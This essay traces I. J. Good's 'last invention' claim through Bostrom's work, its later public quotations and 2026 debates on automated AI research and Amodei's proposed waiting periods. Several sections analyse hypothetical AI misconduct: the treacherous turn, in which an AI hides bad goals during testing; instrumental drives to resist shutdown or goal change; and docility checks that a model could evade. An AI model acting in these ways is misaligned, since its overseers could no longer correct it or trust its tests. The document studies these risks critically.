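Bostrom's first paper on the subject, *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), was a forecast and covered little about who would gain an advantage. He argued that people would build an intellect much smarter than the best human brains "in practically every field" within the first third of the twenty-first century. He left open whether it would be conscious and whether it would run on a computer, a network or living tissue. He excluded companies and the scientific community because they are not single intellects, noting that nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

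Bostrom estimated the brain's computing power by multiplying 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and five bits a signal, which gave an upper limit of about 10¹⁷ operations a second. Moravec's estimate, based on a comparison with the retina, was 10¹⁴. The fastest computer in December 1997 ran at 1.5 × 10¹². If speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom also made "a wild guess" that neuroscientists would know enough for the software in about fifteen years.

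The lower end of Bostrom's hardware forecast held up. In 2005 he noted that IBM's Blue Gene/L had passed Moravec's figure. He was less accurate about software, because he thought that backpropagation, the method used to train today's leading systems, did not scale well. In 2008 he added that he had only outlined a case, and that he thought superintelligence had less than an even chance of arriving by 2033.

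Bostrom discussed control in one short passage, calling it "a contentious topic" whether programmers could guarantee that the machines would always obey people, or at least not harm them. He thought people would build superintelligence if programmers could guarantee this, and probably even if they could not. On this view, Good's condition that the machine be docile affected whether people should welcome it, but had little effect on whether they would build it.

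### Existential risk and the last invention

Four years later, in *Existential Risks*, Bostrom (2002) gave the name "existential risk" to any risk whose bad outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". He listed ways such life might suddenly go extinct, roughly in order of probability, and put a badly programmed superintelligence fourth, after the misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war and the shutdown of a computer simulation that we might be living in.

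The definition has a gap, because a superintelligence is arguably intelligent life from Earth too. If it killed everyone and then filled the galaxy with something worthless, one could say that intelligent life had survived and used its full potential. Bostrom's later paper *Existential Risk* closes the gap by referring to the potential for "desirable future development".

In his 2002 paper, Bostrom counted failure to develop advanced technology as an existential disaster too, which put Good's fear of building the machine too late in the same category as the fear of building it badly. He also suggested that obedience, which Good's claim depended on, may not be enough. He warned that a small group in control of the first superintelligence could choose its goals and impose the group's own values on the world, even if the machine was perfectly docile towards its owners.

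Bostrom also argued that people cannot learn to manage existential risks by trial and error, since nobody gets a second try. He proposed a rule of thumb called "maxipok", which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential disaster. Good had weighed the machine's enormous value against its cost, but under maxipok a policy with a 90 per cent chance of avoiding disaster is better than one with an 89 per cent chance, even if the second promises far greater value.

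In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Bostrom (2003) wrote, "Superintelligence may be the last invention humans ever need to make." He did not cite Good. He kept Good's word "need", softened "is" to "may be" and left out the condition that the machine be docile. His reason was that a superintelligence would be better at research than any human, "and possibly better even than all humans taken together". Good had compared his machine only with one person at a time.

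But Bostrom also addressed control. A few paragraphs later he wrote that "our entire future may hinge" on how people set the machine's first goals, which is the view that the transition is decisive. Following Yudkowsky, he wanted friendliness to be the machine's top goal, and he expected this goal to last, for the reason Yudkowsky illustrated with Gandhi and the pill. He also suggested asking the machine how people would judge an outcome if they had thought about it for a very long time. Yudkowsky published a fuller proposal of this kind a year later.

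Bostrom advised building superintelligence "with great care, as soon as possible". He reasoned that people would have to take this risk sooner or later, and that a superintelligence could then protect them from nanotechnology. Suppose that nanotechnology carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster and superintelligence 30 per cent. If superintelligence comes first and removes the danger from nanotechnology, the total risk is 30 per cent. If nanotechnology comes first, the total is 44 per cent, but it falls to 28 per cent if designers use the delay to cut the risk from superintelligence to 10 per cent. The advice to hurry therefore assumes that extra time does little to make superintelligence safer.

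### A world with one decision-maker

In *What is a Singleton?*, Bostrom (2006) described a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, able to prevent any threat to its supremacy and to control the main features of its domain. A world dictatorship, a democratic world republic or a friendly superintelligence would qualify. A moral code could also qualify if everyone followed it and treated others better for following it. A singleton could let its members pursue very different lives.

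Good's world oracle of 1962, under the United Nations, would have been a singleton if it had enough power, and Cade's world dictatorship certainly would have been one. All singletons can solve global coordination problems, such as arms races. Vinge, and Good in his later years, had expected competition to defeat attempts at control, and a singleton would end that competition.

A singleton would also end the correction that competition provides. If one state goes wrong, others can overtake it, take in its emigrants or intervene, but if a singleton goes bad, as Bostrom put it, "a whole civilization goes bad". Suppose every government has a 10 per cent chance of turning permanently bad. The chance that ten independent governments all do so is one in ten billion, compared with 10 per cent for a singleton. But the chance that at least one of the ten does is 65 per cent, so ten governments would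 be more dangerous than a singleton if a single bad government had weapons that could destroy everyone else.

Bostrom thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, and one route he gave was a decisive lead in artificial intelligence. He added that a singleton, once formed, might be permanently stable.

### Goals and means

A permanent singleton makes the machine's goals all-important. In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), Bostrom made two claims about them. The first, the *orthogonality thesis*, is that more or less any level of intelligence can in principle go with more or less any final goal. Yudkowsky had reached the same view by separating a machine's model of the world from its scoring of outcomes. Bostrom added limits. For instance, a very stupid system may be unable to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that urgently wants to be stupid will not stay intelligent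 for long.

He also tried to show that the thesis does not depend on David Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire. If Hume was right, a machine could know every moral truth and not care. Bostrom argued that even if Hume was wrong, the machine might have a stronger desire for something else, or might lack whatever faculty makes moral truths motivating. By "intelligence" he meant only skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. The philosopher Derek Parfit had imagined a man who cares about his future pain except when it will fall on a Tuesday. The man may be irrational, but he could still be extremely good at planning.

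As a claim about what is possible, the thesis is hard to deny, but it gives no probability that a machine will have bad goals. Engineers choose from the possible designs, and they are trying to make something useful. Bostrom was pessimistic because he thought a simple goal, such as calculating the digits of pi, was probably easier to build in than a concern for human welfare. That was plausible for goals that programmers write down. It is less clear for a system that learns from human behaviour, which may also pick up something like human concerns.

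The second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that some means are useful for almost any end, so an agent with almost any goal has a reason to stay in existence, keep its present goals, become more intelligent, improve its technology and acquire resources. Bostrom credited the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro with the underlying idea but disliked his word "drives", because most people have good reasons to fill out their tax returns without having a drive to do it.

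Even a modest goal can lead a machine to seek unlimited resources. A machine whose goal is to make exactly 32 paperclips could make them, count them, and then keep acquiring resources to recount them, because each check makes success slightly more certain. It would stop only if it had something better to do or if checking had a downside.

Bostrom's account explains why docility is hard to get. A machine whose goal is to calculate digits of pi will calculate fewer of them if people switch it off or change its goal, so it has a reason to resist control even though nobody gave it the goal of gaining power. Good had treated docility as a property that the machine might simply have. In Bostrom's view, almost every other goal works against docility, and designers have to make it one of the machine's goals.

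But a reason to do something is not always decisive. Bostrom gave cases in which an agent would change its own goals, for example to convince a partner that it will keep a promise. He also conceded that the presence of other superintelligences would complicate matters "in ways that we do not currently fully comprehend". The thesis therefore applies most clearly to a machine without rivals.

### The argument of the book

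Bostrom (2014), in *Superintelligence*, joined these pieces into one argument. In a review, Brundage (2015) found it clearer, more rigorous and more comprehensive than the conference papers, edited volumes and journalistic books that had come before. In outline, the argument runs as follows:

1. People can reach superintelligence by several paths, so an obstacle on one path need not prevent it.
2. The takeoff, from roughly human-level machine intelligence to superintelligence, may well be fast.
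3. If it is, the first project to finish may gain a decisive strategic advantage.
4. Whoever holds that advantage can use it to form a singleton.
5. The machine's intelligence does not guarantee that its goals are good (orthogonality).
6. Most goals give it reasons to protect itself and take resources that people need (instrumental convergence).
7. The default outcome is therefore an existential catastrophe, unless people have solved the control problem beforehand.

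The five paths are artificial intelligence, whole brain emulation (scanning a brain and running a copy of it on a computer), biological enhancement, brain–computer interfaces, and better networks and organisations. All but emulation closely match Vinge's 1993 list. Bostrom developed Vinge's distinction between faster minds and better ones, calling them *speed* and *quality* superintelligence. He added *collective* superintelligence, a large group of lesser minds that together far outperform any group today, though in 1998 he had not counted the scientific community as an intellect.

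To support the case for a fast takeoff, Bostrom borrowed a scale from Yudkowsky on which a village idiot and Einstein are almost side by side, far above a mouse. A machine that climbed this scale steadily would seem stupid for years and then pass the whole human range very quickly. The scale is a useful corrective, but its distances are not based on measurement. In chess, however, programs took decades to improve from weak club player to world champion.

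### Optimization power and recalcitrance

Bostrom gave a simple formula for the speed of the takeoff:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

or d*I*/d*t* = *O*/*R*. Optimization power is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. If effort doubles while recalcitrance stays the same, so does the speed of progress.

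What happens next depends on how the two change as the machine improves. In the simplest case the machine does all the work, its effort is proportional to its intelligence (*O* = *aI*), and recalcitrance is constant. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*R*)*I*, which gives *I* = *I*₀e^(*at*/*R*)

This is ordinary exponential growth. If intelligence doubles in the first year, it doubles every year and is about a thousand times as high after ten.

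Now let recalcitrance fall as intelligence rises, so that *R* = *b*/*I*. Then

d*I*/d*t* = (*a*/*b*)*I*², which gives *I* = *I*₀/(1 − *aI*₀*t*/*b*)

The denominator of this fraction reaches zero at *t* = *b*/(*aI*₀), when intelligence becomes infinite. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, as in Yudkowsky's 1996 series.

Recalcitrance could also rise. If it rises in proportion to intelligence, the machine's growing effort only offsets the added difficulty, and intelligence increases by the same amount every year. Exponential growth is thus the exact boundary between an explosion and a slowdown. The formula alone gives no reason to expect either.

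The choice of scale also matters, as Chalmers had noted. On a logarithmic scale, the exponential case becomes a straight line and its recalcitrance seems to rise. The finite-time case depends less on the scale, because the logarithm of intelligence goes to infinity at the same moment as intelligence itself. But the formula is nearly a definition of recalcitrance, and it can't be used to predict anything until someone measures its terms, as economists have since tried to do for AI research.

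Bostrom's reasons for expecting an explosion came from outside the equation. He thought effort would jump after a *crossover*, the point at which the system does most of the work of improving itself. If people supply ten units of effort and the machine supplies one, doubling the machine's ability raises the total by 9 per cent. Once the machine supplies a hundred units, the same doubling raises the total by 91 per cent. Progress can therefore look unremarkable for a long time before it speeds up.

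He also suggested that recalcitrance might be low around human level, because the machine could expand onto spare hardware or read the whole internet. This argument is weaker, because developers have every reason to use cheap hardware and existing text as soon as they help. Developers trained today's language models on much of the public internet while the models were still far below human level in many respects.

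### From a lead to the default outcome

Bostrom divided takeoffs into fast (minutes, hours or days), moderate (months or years) and slow (decades or centuries). In a fast takeoff, one project would almost certainly complete its takeoff before the next began. In a slow one, several projects would probably advance together. Rivals in past technology races were often months or a few years apart, so a moderate takeoff could produce either outcome.

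A decisive strategic advantage does not have to produce a singleton. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thought an AI might be less hesitant, because it need not share the human doubts, scruples and internal disagreements that restrain governments. The United States had few nuclear weapons in that period, so it is debatable whether they gave it a decisive advantage. If they did not, the case shows little about what a holder of such an advantage would do.

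The step to catastrophe relies on what Bostrom called the *treacherous turn*. If an AI with bad goals understands its situation, it will behave well while it is weak, because people would otherwise correct it or shut it down. Once it is strong enough, it stops cooperating. An AI's good behaviour during testing is therefore poor evidence that its goals are safe.

How weak passing tests is as evidence of safety depends on how well an unsafe machine can pretend. Suppose a machine has even odds of being safe and faces ten independent tests that a safe machine always passes. If an unsafe machine passes each test half the time, a perfect record raises the chance that the machine is safe to 99.9 per cent. If an unsafe machine passes each test 99 per cent of the time, the chance rises only to 52.5 per cent. If an unsafe machine always passes, the tests are useless. However, an unsafe machine that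 expected its makers to replace it soon might risk acting early, which would give them a warning.

The machine also does not have to be treacherous from the beginning. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) published a commentary on Bostrom's three kinds of "malignant" failure. In *perverse instantiation*, the machine achieves its goal in a way its makers would hate. For example, a machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces. In *infrastructure profusion*, it uses up everything within reach to pursue its goal, like the machine that turned the solar system into a calculator. In *mind crime*, it mistreats conscious minds that it has simulated. The first two require only a machine that follows its instructions literally and is too powerful to stop.

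### From a clause to four chapters

Bostrom opened the book with a fable in which some sparrows decide to find an owl's egg and raise the owl to help them. One of them, Scronkfinkle, wants to learn to tame owls first, but an elder replies that finding an egg will be hard enough, and the flock flies off. The two or three who stay behind soon discover that taming is hard to work on without an owl to practise on. Bostrom dedicated the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

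The fable reverses Good's order, in which people would build the machine first and it would then teach them how to control it. Bostrom wanted people to solve the control problem, which he defined as "how to control what the superintelligence would do", before the machine existed. He wrote in the preface that "we will only get one chance", because an unfriendly superintelligence would stop people from replacing it or changing its preferences.

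In the first chapter of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom quoted Good's passage from the definition of the machine to the words "keep it under control". The quotation therefore includes the docility condition, which his own 2003 sentence had omitted. He did not discuss the condition at that point, saying only that an intelligence explosion would carry major existential risks and that people should take the prospect very seriously even if its probability were moderately small.

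Good's paper states the condition in 16 words. Bostrom's real response takes up much of the rest of his book, including four of its fifteen chapters, about 75 of 260 pages, on how to control a superintelligence or what to make it want. He divides the methods into two groups. *Capability control* limits what the machine can do, for example by confining it, stunting it or setting tripwires that shut it down. *Motivation selection* shapes what it wants.

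Bostrom expected capability control to be temporary at best, for much the same reasons as Vinge. The alternative was to shape the machine's motivation, which meant giving it human values that nobody can write down in full. His leading example of *indirect normativity* was Yudkowsky's proposal that the machine should work out what humanity would want if people knew more. This partly revives Good's hope that a machine could tell people how to control it. People would now ask it about values instead, but they would first have to give it the goal of finding the right answer.

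Good's docile machine most resembles what Bostrom called an *oracle*, a system that only answers questions. Oracles are easier to confine than machines that act, and people can compare answers from several of them. Like Good's machine, though, an oracle may give harmful advice on purpose, and even a trustworthy one gives great power to whoever asks the questions.

The American stock market crash of 6 May 2010 shows what Bostrom meant by preparing in advance. An automatic program began selling a large number of futures contracts at a rate tied to the volume of trading. Other programs were passing the contracts back and forth, which raised the volume, so the first program sold even faster. At the lowest point, shares had lost a trillion dollars in value. An automatic circuit breaker then stopped trading in the contracts for five seconds, and prices soon began to recover. Bostrom stressed that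 these programs were not intelligent and posed a different kind of threat. But the selling program had followed its instructions exactly, and the circuit breaker worked because people had installed it beforehand and it could act without waiting for them.

In the preface to *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom called the challenge of superintelligence "probably the last challenge we will ever face". If people succeed in controlling the superintelligence, it can take care of later problems, and if they fail, they will not be in a position to face any. Good had thought the last thing people needed to do was invent the machine, whereas Bostrom thought it was to control it.

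### What Bostrom left out

By 2014 Yudkowsky had influenced Bostrom more than Good or Vinge had. The two had also written a paper together, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which ends with the problem of how to get machines cleverer than people to use their intelligence for good. But Bostrom was selective about what he took from Good, Vinge and Yudkowsky.

Bostrom dropped the word "singularity", which he had still used in 2003 for a sudden takeoff. He complained that people had used it in too many senses and that it had acquired an "unholy (yet almost millenarian) aura". He also gave little weight to economic growth curves. Hanson had estimated that the economy doubled every 224,000 years among hunter-gatherers, every 909 years in farming societies and every 6.3 years in industrial ones. Another jump of that size would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks, but Bostrom thought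 there were better reasons to take an intelligence explosion seriously.

Bostrom no longer offered a date for human-level machine intelligence. He reported surveys of experts whose median answers gave it a 10 per cent chance by 2022, 50 per cent by 2040 and 90 per cent by 2075. He thought the experts put too little weight on later dates, but he expected superintelligence to follow more quickly than they did. They gave a 75 per cent chance that it would arrive within thirty years of human-level intelligence. His caution about dates was sensible. In the same chapter he wrote that programs might beat the human world champion at Go in about a decade if they kept improving at the same rate, but DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the leading players in 2016 and 2017.

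Bostrom also rejected the idea that a superintelligence would be unknowable. In 2012 he gave three ways to predict what one would do: from the goal its designers had successfully built in, from the human brain they had copied, or from the means that are useful for almost any goal. None of these reveals the machine's particular actions. The third gives the most surprising result, because people may still be able to predict that a machine nobody understands will seek resources. The New Yorker's profile *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) quotes Bostrom as saying that humanity's very long-term future "may be relatively easy to predict", which is almost the opposite of what Vinge had thought.

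Finally, Bostrom did not share Good's certainty that an explosion would follow. He wrote that many of the points in his book were "probably wrong", and that he might have missed something that would overturn his conclusions. He still thought the alternatives were substantially worse, including the common view that people could safely ignore the subject for now.

### How well the chain holds

An argument with so many steps can be improbable even when each step is likely. If each of five steps has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given the ones before, the chance that all five are true is 33 per cent. That chance is 77 per cent if each step has a 95 per cent chance, and 3 per cent if each has a 50 per cent chance. Bostrom did not give a figure for the whole argument. He could accept any of these and still say that the subject deserves serious work, but they would justify very different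 sacrifices.

The steps also depend on one another, mostly through the speed of the takeoff. A fast takeoff makes a decisive lead more likely, leaves less time to correct mistakes and gives people no weaker machines to learn from. A slow takeoff weakens all three effects. The sparrows in Bostrom's fable could then practise on an owlet, and their elder's plan to get an owl first and work out how to tame it later would look less foolish. Bostrom's answer is the treacherous turn: a machine that behaves well while it is weak may turn against people once it is strong. But that answer requires weak machines to be good at hiding their goals, and researchers can look for early, clumsy attempts to hide them.

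In one chapter of the book, Bostrom considers a world with many competing superintelligent systems instead of a single dominant one. People might lose their wages as horses lost their work to engines, and competition could erode the things people value. A singleton might also form later. His general concern about the future therefore does not depend on one project getting far ahead, but the argument for it in this scenario is a separate one. The danger here comes from competition and ownership, and people could face it even if every machine did exactly what its owner wanted.

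Bostrom's picture of an agent with one fixed goal is harder to defend. In 2003 he said that his argument for lasting goals applied to a machine with "a definite, declarative goal-structure", and that it need not apply to humans, who may have no top goal. He recommended building machines with such a structure, but developers did not, and nobody writes a top goal into today's neural networks. These networks may be more like humans, with tendencies that conflict and shift, which weakens the case that they will defend a goal above all else. The lack of a written goal also removes the safeguard Bostrom wanted, because people cannot simply read the network's goals and check them.

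Another criticism, related to Chollet's, concerns the link between intelligence and power. Bostrom started by observing that the fate of gorillas depends more on people than on gorillas, because people have cleverer brains. *The intelligence explosion revisited* (2018) distinguishes an individual's intelligence from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems with tools and other technology. People had much the same brains for tens of thousands of years before they could decide the fate of other species across the planet, so that power must come largely from what they had accumulated. Bostrom acknowledged this when he wrote that the human advantage had "compounded over time". A machine that had read everything people have written would still need factories, laboratories and allies, and gaining a decisive advantage would depend as much on how quickly it could get them as on how clever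 it was.

Even if the whole chain holds, solving the control problem may not be the last challenge. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* says an intelligence explosion would bring many problems at once, too fast for institutions that rely on long deliberation and trial and error. A superintelligence with good goals could solve some of them, but others would arrive before it did. For example, agreements to share power may be possible only before anyone knows who will hold it.

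## The claim after Bostrom's book, 2014 to 2026

Good's sentence reached a wide public mostly in fragments. The title of Barrat's 2013 book, *Our Final Invention*, omits the word "need" and the condition that the machine be docile, although in the text he criticised other writers for omitting that condition. He took the title of his second book, *The Intelligence Explosion* (2025), from another of Good's phrases.

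### From the last invention to the last event

In May 2014 the physicists Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek and the computer scientist Stuart Russell used the film *Transcendence* to ask whether people were taking AI seriously enough. They wrote in The Independent's *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence* that success in creating AI would be the biggest event in human history, but that it might also be the last, "unless we learn how to avoid the risks".

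Changing "invention" to "event" alters the claim substantially. People can still be alive after the last invention, with nothing they need to do, but nobody is left after the last event in human history. The article did mention benefits, with an end to war, disease and poverty high on the list in the version that the Center for Genetics and Society reposted, but the word "last" no longer has anything to do with them. The "unless" clause replaces the docility condition. Good wanted the machine to tell people how to control it, whereas here people have to learn this for themselves, so they do not have to rely on the machine's honesty.

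Others soon dropped the clause. TED ended the sentence at "the last" in its collection of quotations and credited Hawking alone. The notice for a 2015 event, World Science Festival's *Caution*, also left the clause out and added that "we're getting closer to that day". In the University of Cambridge's *The best or worst thing to happen to humanity*, Hawking kept the clause when he spoke about a new research centre, but softened "would" to "could".

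In November 2017 he replaced "last" with "worst", saying in a Lisbon speech that AI could be the biggest event in the history of civilisation, "Or the worst. We just don't know" (Fortune, 2017). "Worst" is weaker than "last", because people can recover from the worst event in their history. He still made the outcome depend on whether people learn to prepare for the risks and avoid them.

### Bostrom at TED

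Bostrom wrote in 2003 that superintelligence "may be" the last invention humans ever need to make. In his 2015 TED talk, *What happens when our computers get smarter than we are?*, he changed "may be" to "is". In the transcript on Amara, he delivers that line without a condition about seven and a half minutes in. The condition comes eight minutes later, when he asks people to solve the control problem in advance. He feared that somebody would work out how to build superintelligence before working out how to make it safe. He also allowed that some of the safety work might have to wait until people knew how the machine would be designed, a partial concession to the elder sparrow in his fable.

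TED's summary of the talk quotes the line by itself. TED's profile of Bostrom credits his book with "the ominous idea" that the first ultraintelligent machine is the last invention people need ever make. These are Good's words without the docility condition. Good had presented the idea as good news, provided that the condition held.

Other journalists made a similar choice. The New Yorker used the phrase "doomsday invention" for its profile of Bostrom that year, and quoted the AI researcher Oren Etzioni calling the fear of machine intelligence a "Frankenstein complex". Urban's *The AI Revolution* (2015), a long and popular retelling of Bostrom's argument, used the phrase "Our Immortality or Our Extinction".

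One exception was the neuroscientist Christof Koch, who kept the docility condition when he quoted Good in "Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?", his review of Bostrom's book for *Scientific American*. Koch argued that the danger depends on a machine's goals, not its intelligence. A narrow program told to maximise investment returns at all costs might start a war and profit from it. If Koch is right, people need docile machines long before any machine is capable enough to be the last invention.

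### Two titles and a change of emphasis

In 2025 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of Yudkowsky's institute, MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The title implies that any superintelligence would be humanity's last invention because it would kill everyone, but the text restricts the claim to one built with anything like present techniques and understanding, which leaves room for a safe one later. MIRI's *The Problem* (2024) restricts the claim by date instead, predicting "an unprecedented catastrophe" if people develop smarter-than-human AI this decade. That is close to a literal reading of Good's 1998 note, in which extinction depended on building the machine early.

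In *Deep Utopia* (2024), Bostrom turned to what happens if things go well. He imagined a "solved world", in which machines can do everything people now do for practical reasons, and asked what would still give life a purpose. Clarke had raised the question in 1968, but Bostrom took it further. People without jobs could still exercise to stay healthy or study to learn something. If a machine could give them health and knowledge directly, those activities would lose their practical point too. Bostrom was examining the word "need" in Good's claim, and he assumed that people had already met its docility condition.

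His *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) is about when to build superintelligence, judged by the interests of people already alive. He compared building it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since everyone now alive will die of something. Suppose that a machine built today has a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone, that further research would halve that risk, and that 1 per cent of people now alive die each year of other causes. If the research takes ten years, a person alive today has about an 81 per cent chance of living to benefit, compared with 80 per cent if the machine is built now. If it takes twenty years, the chance falls to 74 per cent.

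Under Bostrom's earlier rule, maxipok, both delays would be worthwhile, because both halve the risk that humanity has no future. The difference comes from whose interests count. Under many of the assumptions Bostrom tried, the best plan was to move quickly until the machine was nearly ready and then pause briefly before using it fully.

### What the heads of the companies say

Several heads of AI companies have adopted Vinge's term "singularity". According to The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, Sam Altman of OpenAI believes that the singularity has arrived, and Elon Musk had said so a few weeks earlier. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said humanity was in its "foothills". Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips that AI runs on, dismissed such talk as "made up". In *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here*, Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reported an expert's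 view that OpenAI's recent Hugging Face breach did not prove Altman right.

These claims are about dates and include no condition about control. They also use the word "singularity" loosely. Vinge meant the end of the human era, but OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) states that people still set the company's research priorities, choose which ideas to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. If so, Altman can only mean that progress has become very fast.

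The companies' written plans do contain a condition. In the same report, OpenAI says that whether to proceed with rapid self-improvement "must depend on our ability to preserve human control". It also says it is automating research partly because this could help solve alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend. This is close to Good's original clause, since people would build a capable machine and then have it help them work out how to control such machines.

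The old difficulty returns, because people have to be able to trust the machine's research. But this machine can be much weaker than the ultraintelligent one Good described, so people have a better chance of checking its work. Even so, Anthropic says in a report described by The Decoder that whether anyone could solve alignment during full self-improvement is "something we are least certain about". The company fears that rare faults could multiply from one generation of models to the next "until we lose control of them".

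### Research handed over in stages

Good's intelligence explosion begins with one machine, the first to surpass everyone at every intellectual task. In 2026, several companies are instead automating their research a piece at a time.

Anthropic estimated that its model Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1 per cent in February. People supervised the work, and the estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models. In an earlier experiment on difficult moments in real research sessions, Claude's choice of what to do next matched the human researcher's judgement 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent by April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

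Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reported OpenAI's estimate that in October agents at the company completed 46 per cent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs but failed 75 per cent of the tasks that involved writing code to run finished models.

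Progress looks fast on outside tests too. METR measures the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time, where length is how long a skilled human would take. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that this length doubles about every 3.6 months and now reaches 27 hours on some tasks with checkable answers.

None of this yet means that people no longer need to invent. If AI did 46 per cent of a project instantly and people did the rest at their usual pace, the project would take 54 per cent of the usual time, which is less than twice as fast. At 90 per cent it would be ten times as fast, and at 99 per cent a hundred times. Most of the acceleration comes from the last few per cent, which are probably the hardest to automate. Anthropic's experience in August fits this. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*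 (2026) reports that AI had made the company's research significantly faster, but that the company did not yet believe it was moving twice as fast.

The 46 per cent also depends on which tasks researchers hand over. They presumably choose tasks the agents have a fair chance of finishing, which makes the agents look more capable than they are across research as a whole. As the agents improve, researchers will give them harder tasks, so the figure could stay the same even as the agents get better. Cost matters too. Udinmwen reports that AI researchers use up to $23,000 worth of coding agents a day, and at that price it may still be worthwhile for people to do some of the work themselves.

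If models continue to take over research gradually, nobody will be able to say which invention was the last one people needed to make. Each model is partly the work of the one before, and people's share of the work shrinks without reaching zero on any particular day. Control also has to be reconsidered with each model. Good asked about the docility of a single machine, but a company now has to ask about each new model while it already relies on the previous one. At least two companies reached this stage in the same year, which so far looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's.

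### Famous theorems and ordinary judgement

AI has gone much further in mathematics. A proof found with AI settled the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026. On 2 December Anthropic posted a five-page paper, signed by Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem, a decades-old question about infinite-dimensional spaces. The LessWrong writer djbinder counted 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as resolved within six months, more than from 1992 to 2025.

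These results refute the objection, which Hartree took from Ada Lovelace, that a machine can do only what we know how to order it to do. Nobody knew how to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Good's claim has started to come true in mathematics, where people no longer need to find some important proofs themselves.

Mathematics is also an unusually favourable field, because a mathematician does not have to wait for experiments and a computer can check the answer. People had also spent decades, sometimes more than a century, deciding that the famous problems were worth solving. A machine that can solve them may be much worse at finding new problems worth solving, or at designing a drug, where somebody has to test each idea on patients.

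In 2001 Yudkowsky discussed a machine that turns the solar system into computers to solve the Riemann hypothesis, and Bostrom used a similar example in his TED talk. Nothing like that happened, but the systems involved could not have seized a planet, so the outcome is no evidence about what a superintelligence with a badly chosen goal would do. It does show that people can sometimes get what they wanted from a superintelligence without building one.

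For *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI tested six recent models on tasks from its own staff's work. None of them met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and struggled to pick out the key findings.

This is good evidence that Epoch still needs people to decide what is worth finding and to notice when they have found it. It is weaker evidence about invention in general, because the tasks came from a single organisation and companies replace their models every few months. Human researchers also mostly reuse existing ideas, and a field can advance on a few new ones.

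The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This is a problem for Good's plan because even a docile machine, willing to tell people how to control it, could recommend its own plan over a better one.

### A wait before the next machine

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called in September for slower progress in AI capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, so he was asking for limits on his own company too. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would include a speed limit on self-improvement. At the extreme, he wrote, a model would build its successor, which would build the next, "without any human intervention and understanding". This is Good's intelligence explosion, and Amodei thinks it would be dangerous for any company to start one.

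He suggested a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could lengthen. During that time nobody could use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future models. Anthropic has adopted a 14-day version as an experiment, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) reports that the delay could grow.

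A wait of this kind would limit the speed of an intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky's 1996 series reached infinity in four years because each round took half as long as the one before. If every round must include a 90-day wait, there can be only about four rounds a year, however fast the machines think. If each round doubled the models' ability, they would improve 16-fold in a year. With a 14-day wait, there could be 26 rounds and a gain of about 67 million-fold.

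Companies could respond by making each round a bigger step, or by improving their models in steps too small to count as "significantly" more capable. They could also keep using their older models for research while they waited. The forecaster Eli Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project tried to estimate the real delay. They generously assumed that the rule would cover every small improvement from January 2027. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, gives these median results, which he calls highly uncertain:

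| Waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

Lifland welcomes the idea but wants a longer wait. He thinks that making superintelligence safe will take many years, and that the United States cannot wait that long alone because its lead over China is much shorter. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, is harsher. He had compared Amodei's first essay to slowing a car from 90 kilometres an hour to 50 in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, when the driver ought to stop. After reading the second essay, he changed the 50 to 85. He assumed, optimistically in his view, that six more generations would separate the start of the runaway from the dangerous level, so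 the 14-day waits would total 84 days.

In 1959, Good had wanted a longer transition, but he hoped to get it by having people build modest machines sooner, which could also have brought the intelligence explosion forward. Amodei's plan avoids this risk because it holds back only the strongest models. To some extent Good got his wish anyway. He had wrongly expected an artificial brain to be of little use until it was nearly ready to explode, but people have had years of practice with useful systems that had not reached that point.

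The two men wanted the time for different things. Good hoped that people would adapt to the machines, but society cannot adapt to much in 90 days. A company can use 90 days to test each model, including whether it is docile, before letting it shape its successor. The check for docility will fail if the model can hide its goals, as Bostrom feared it might.

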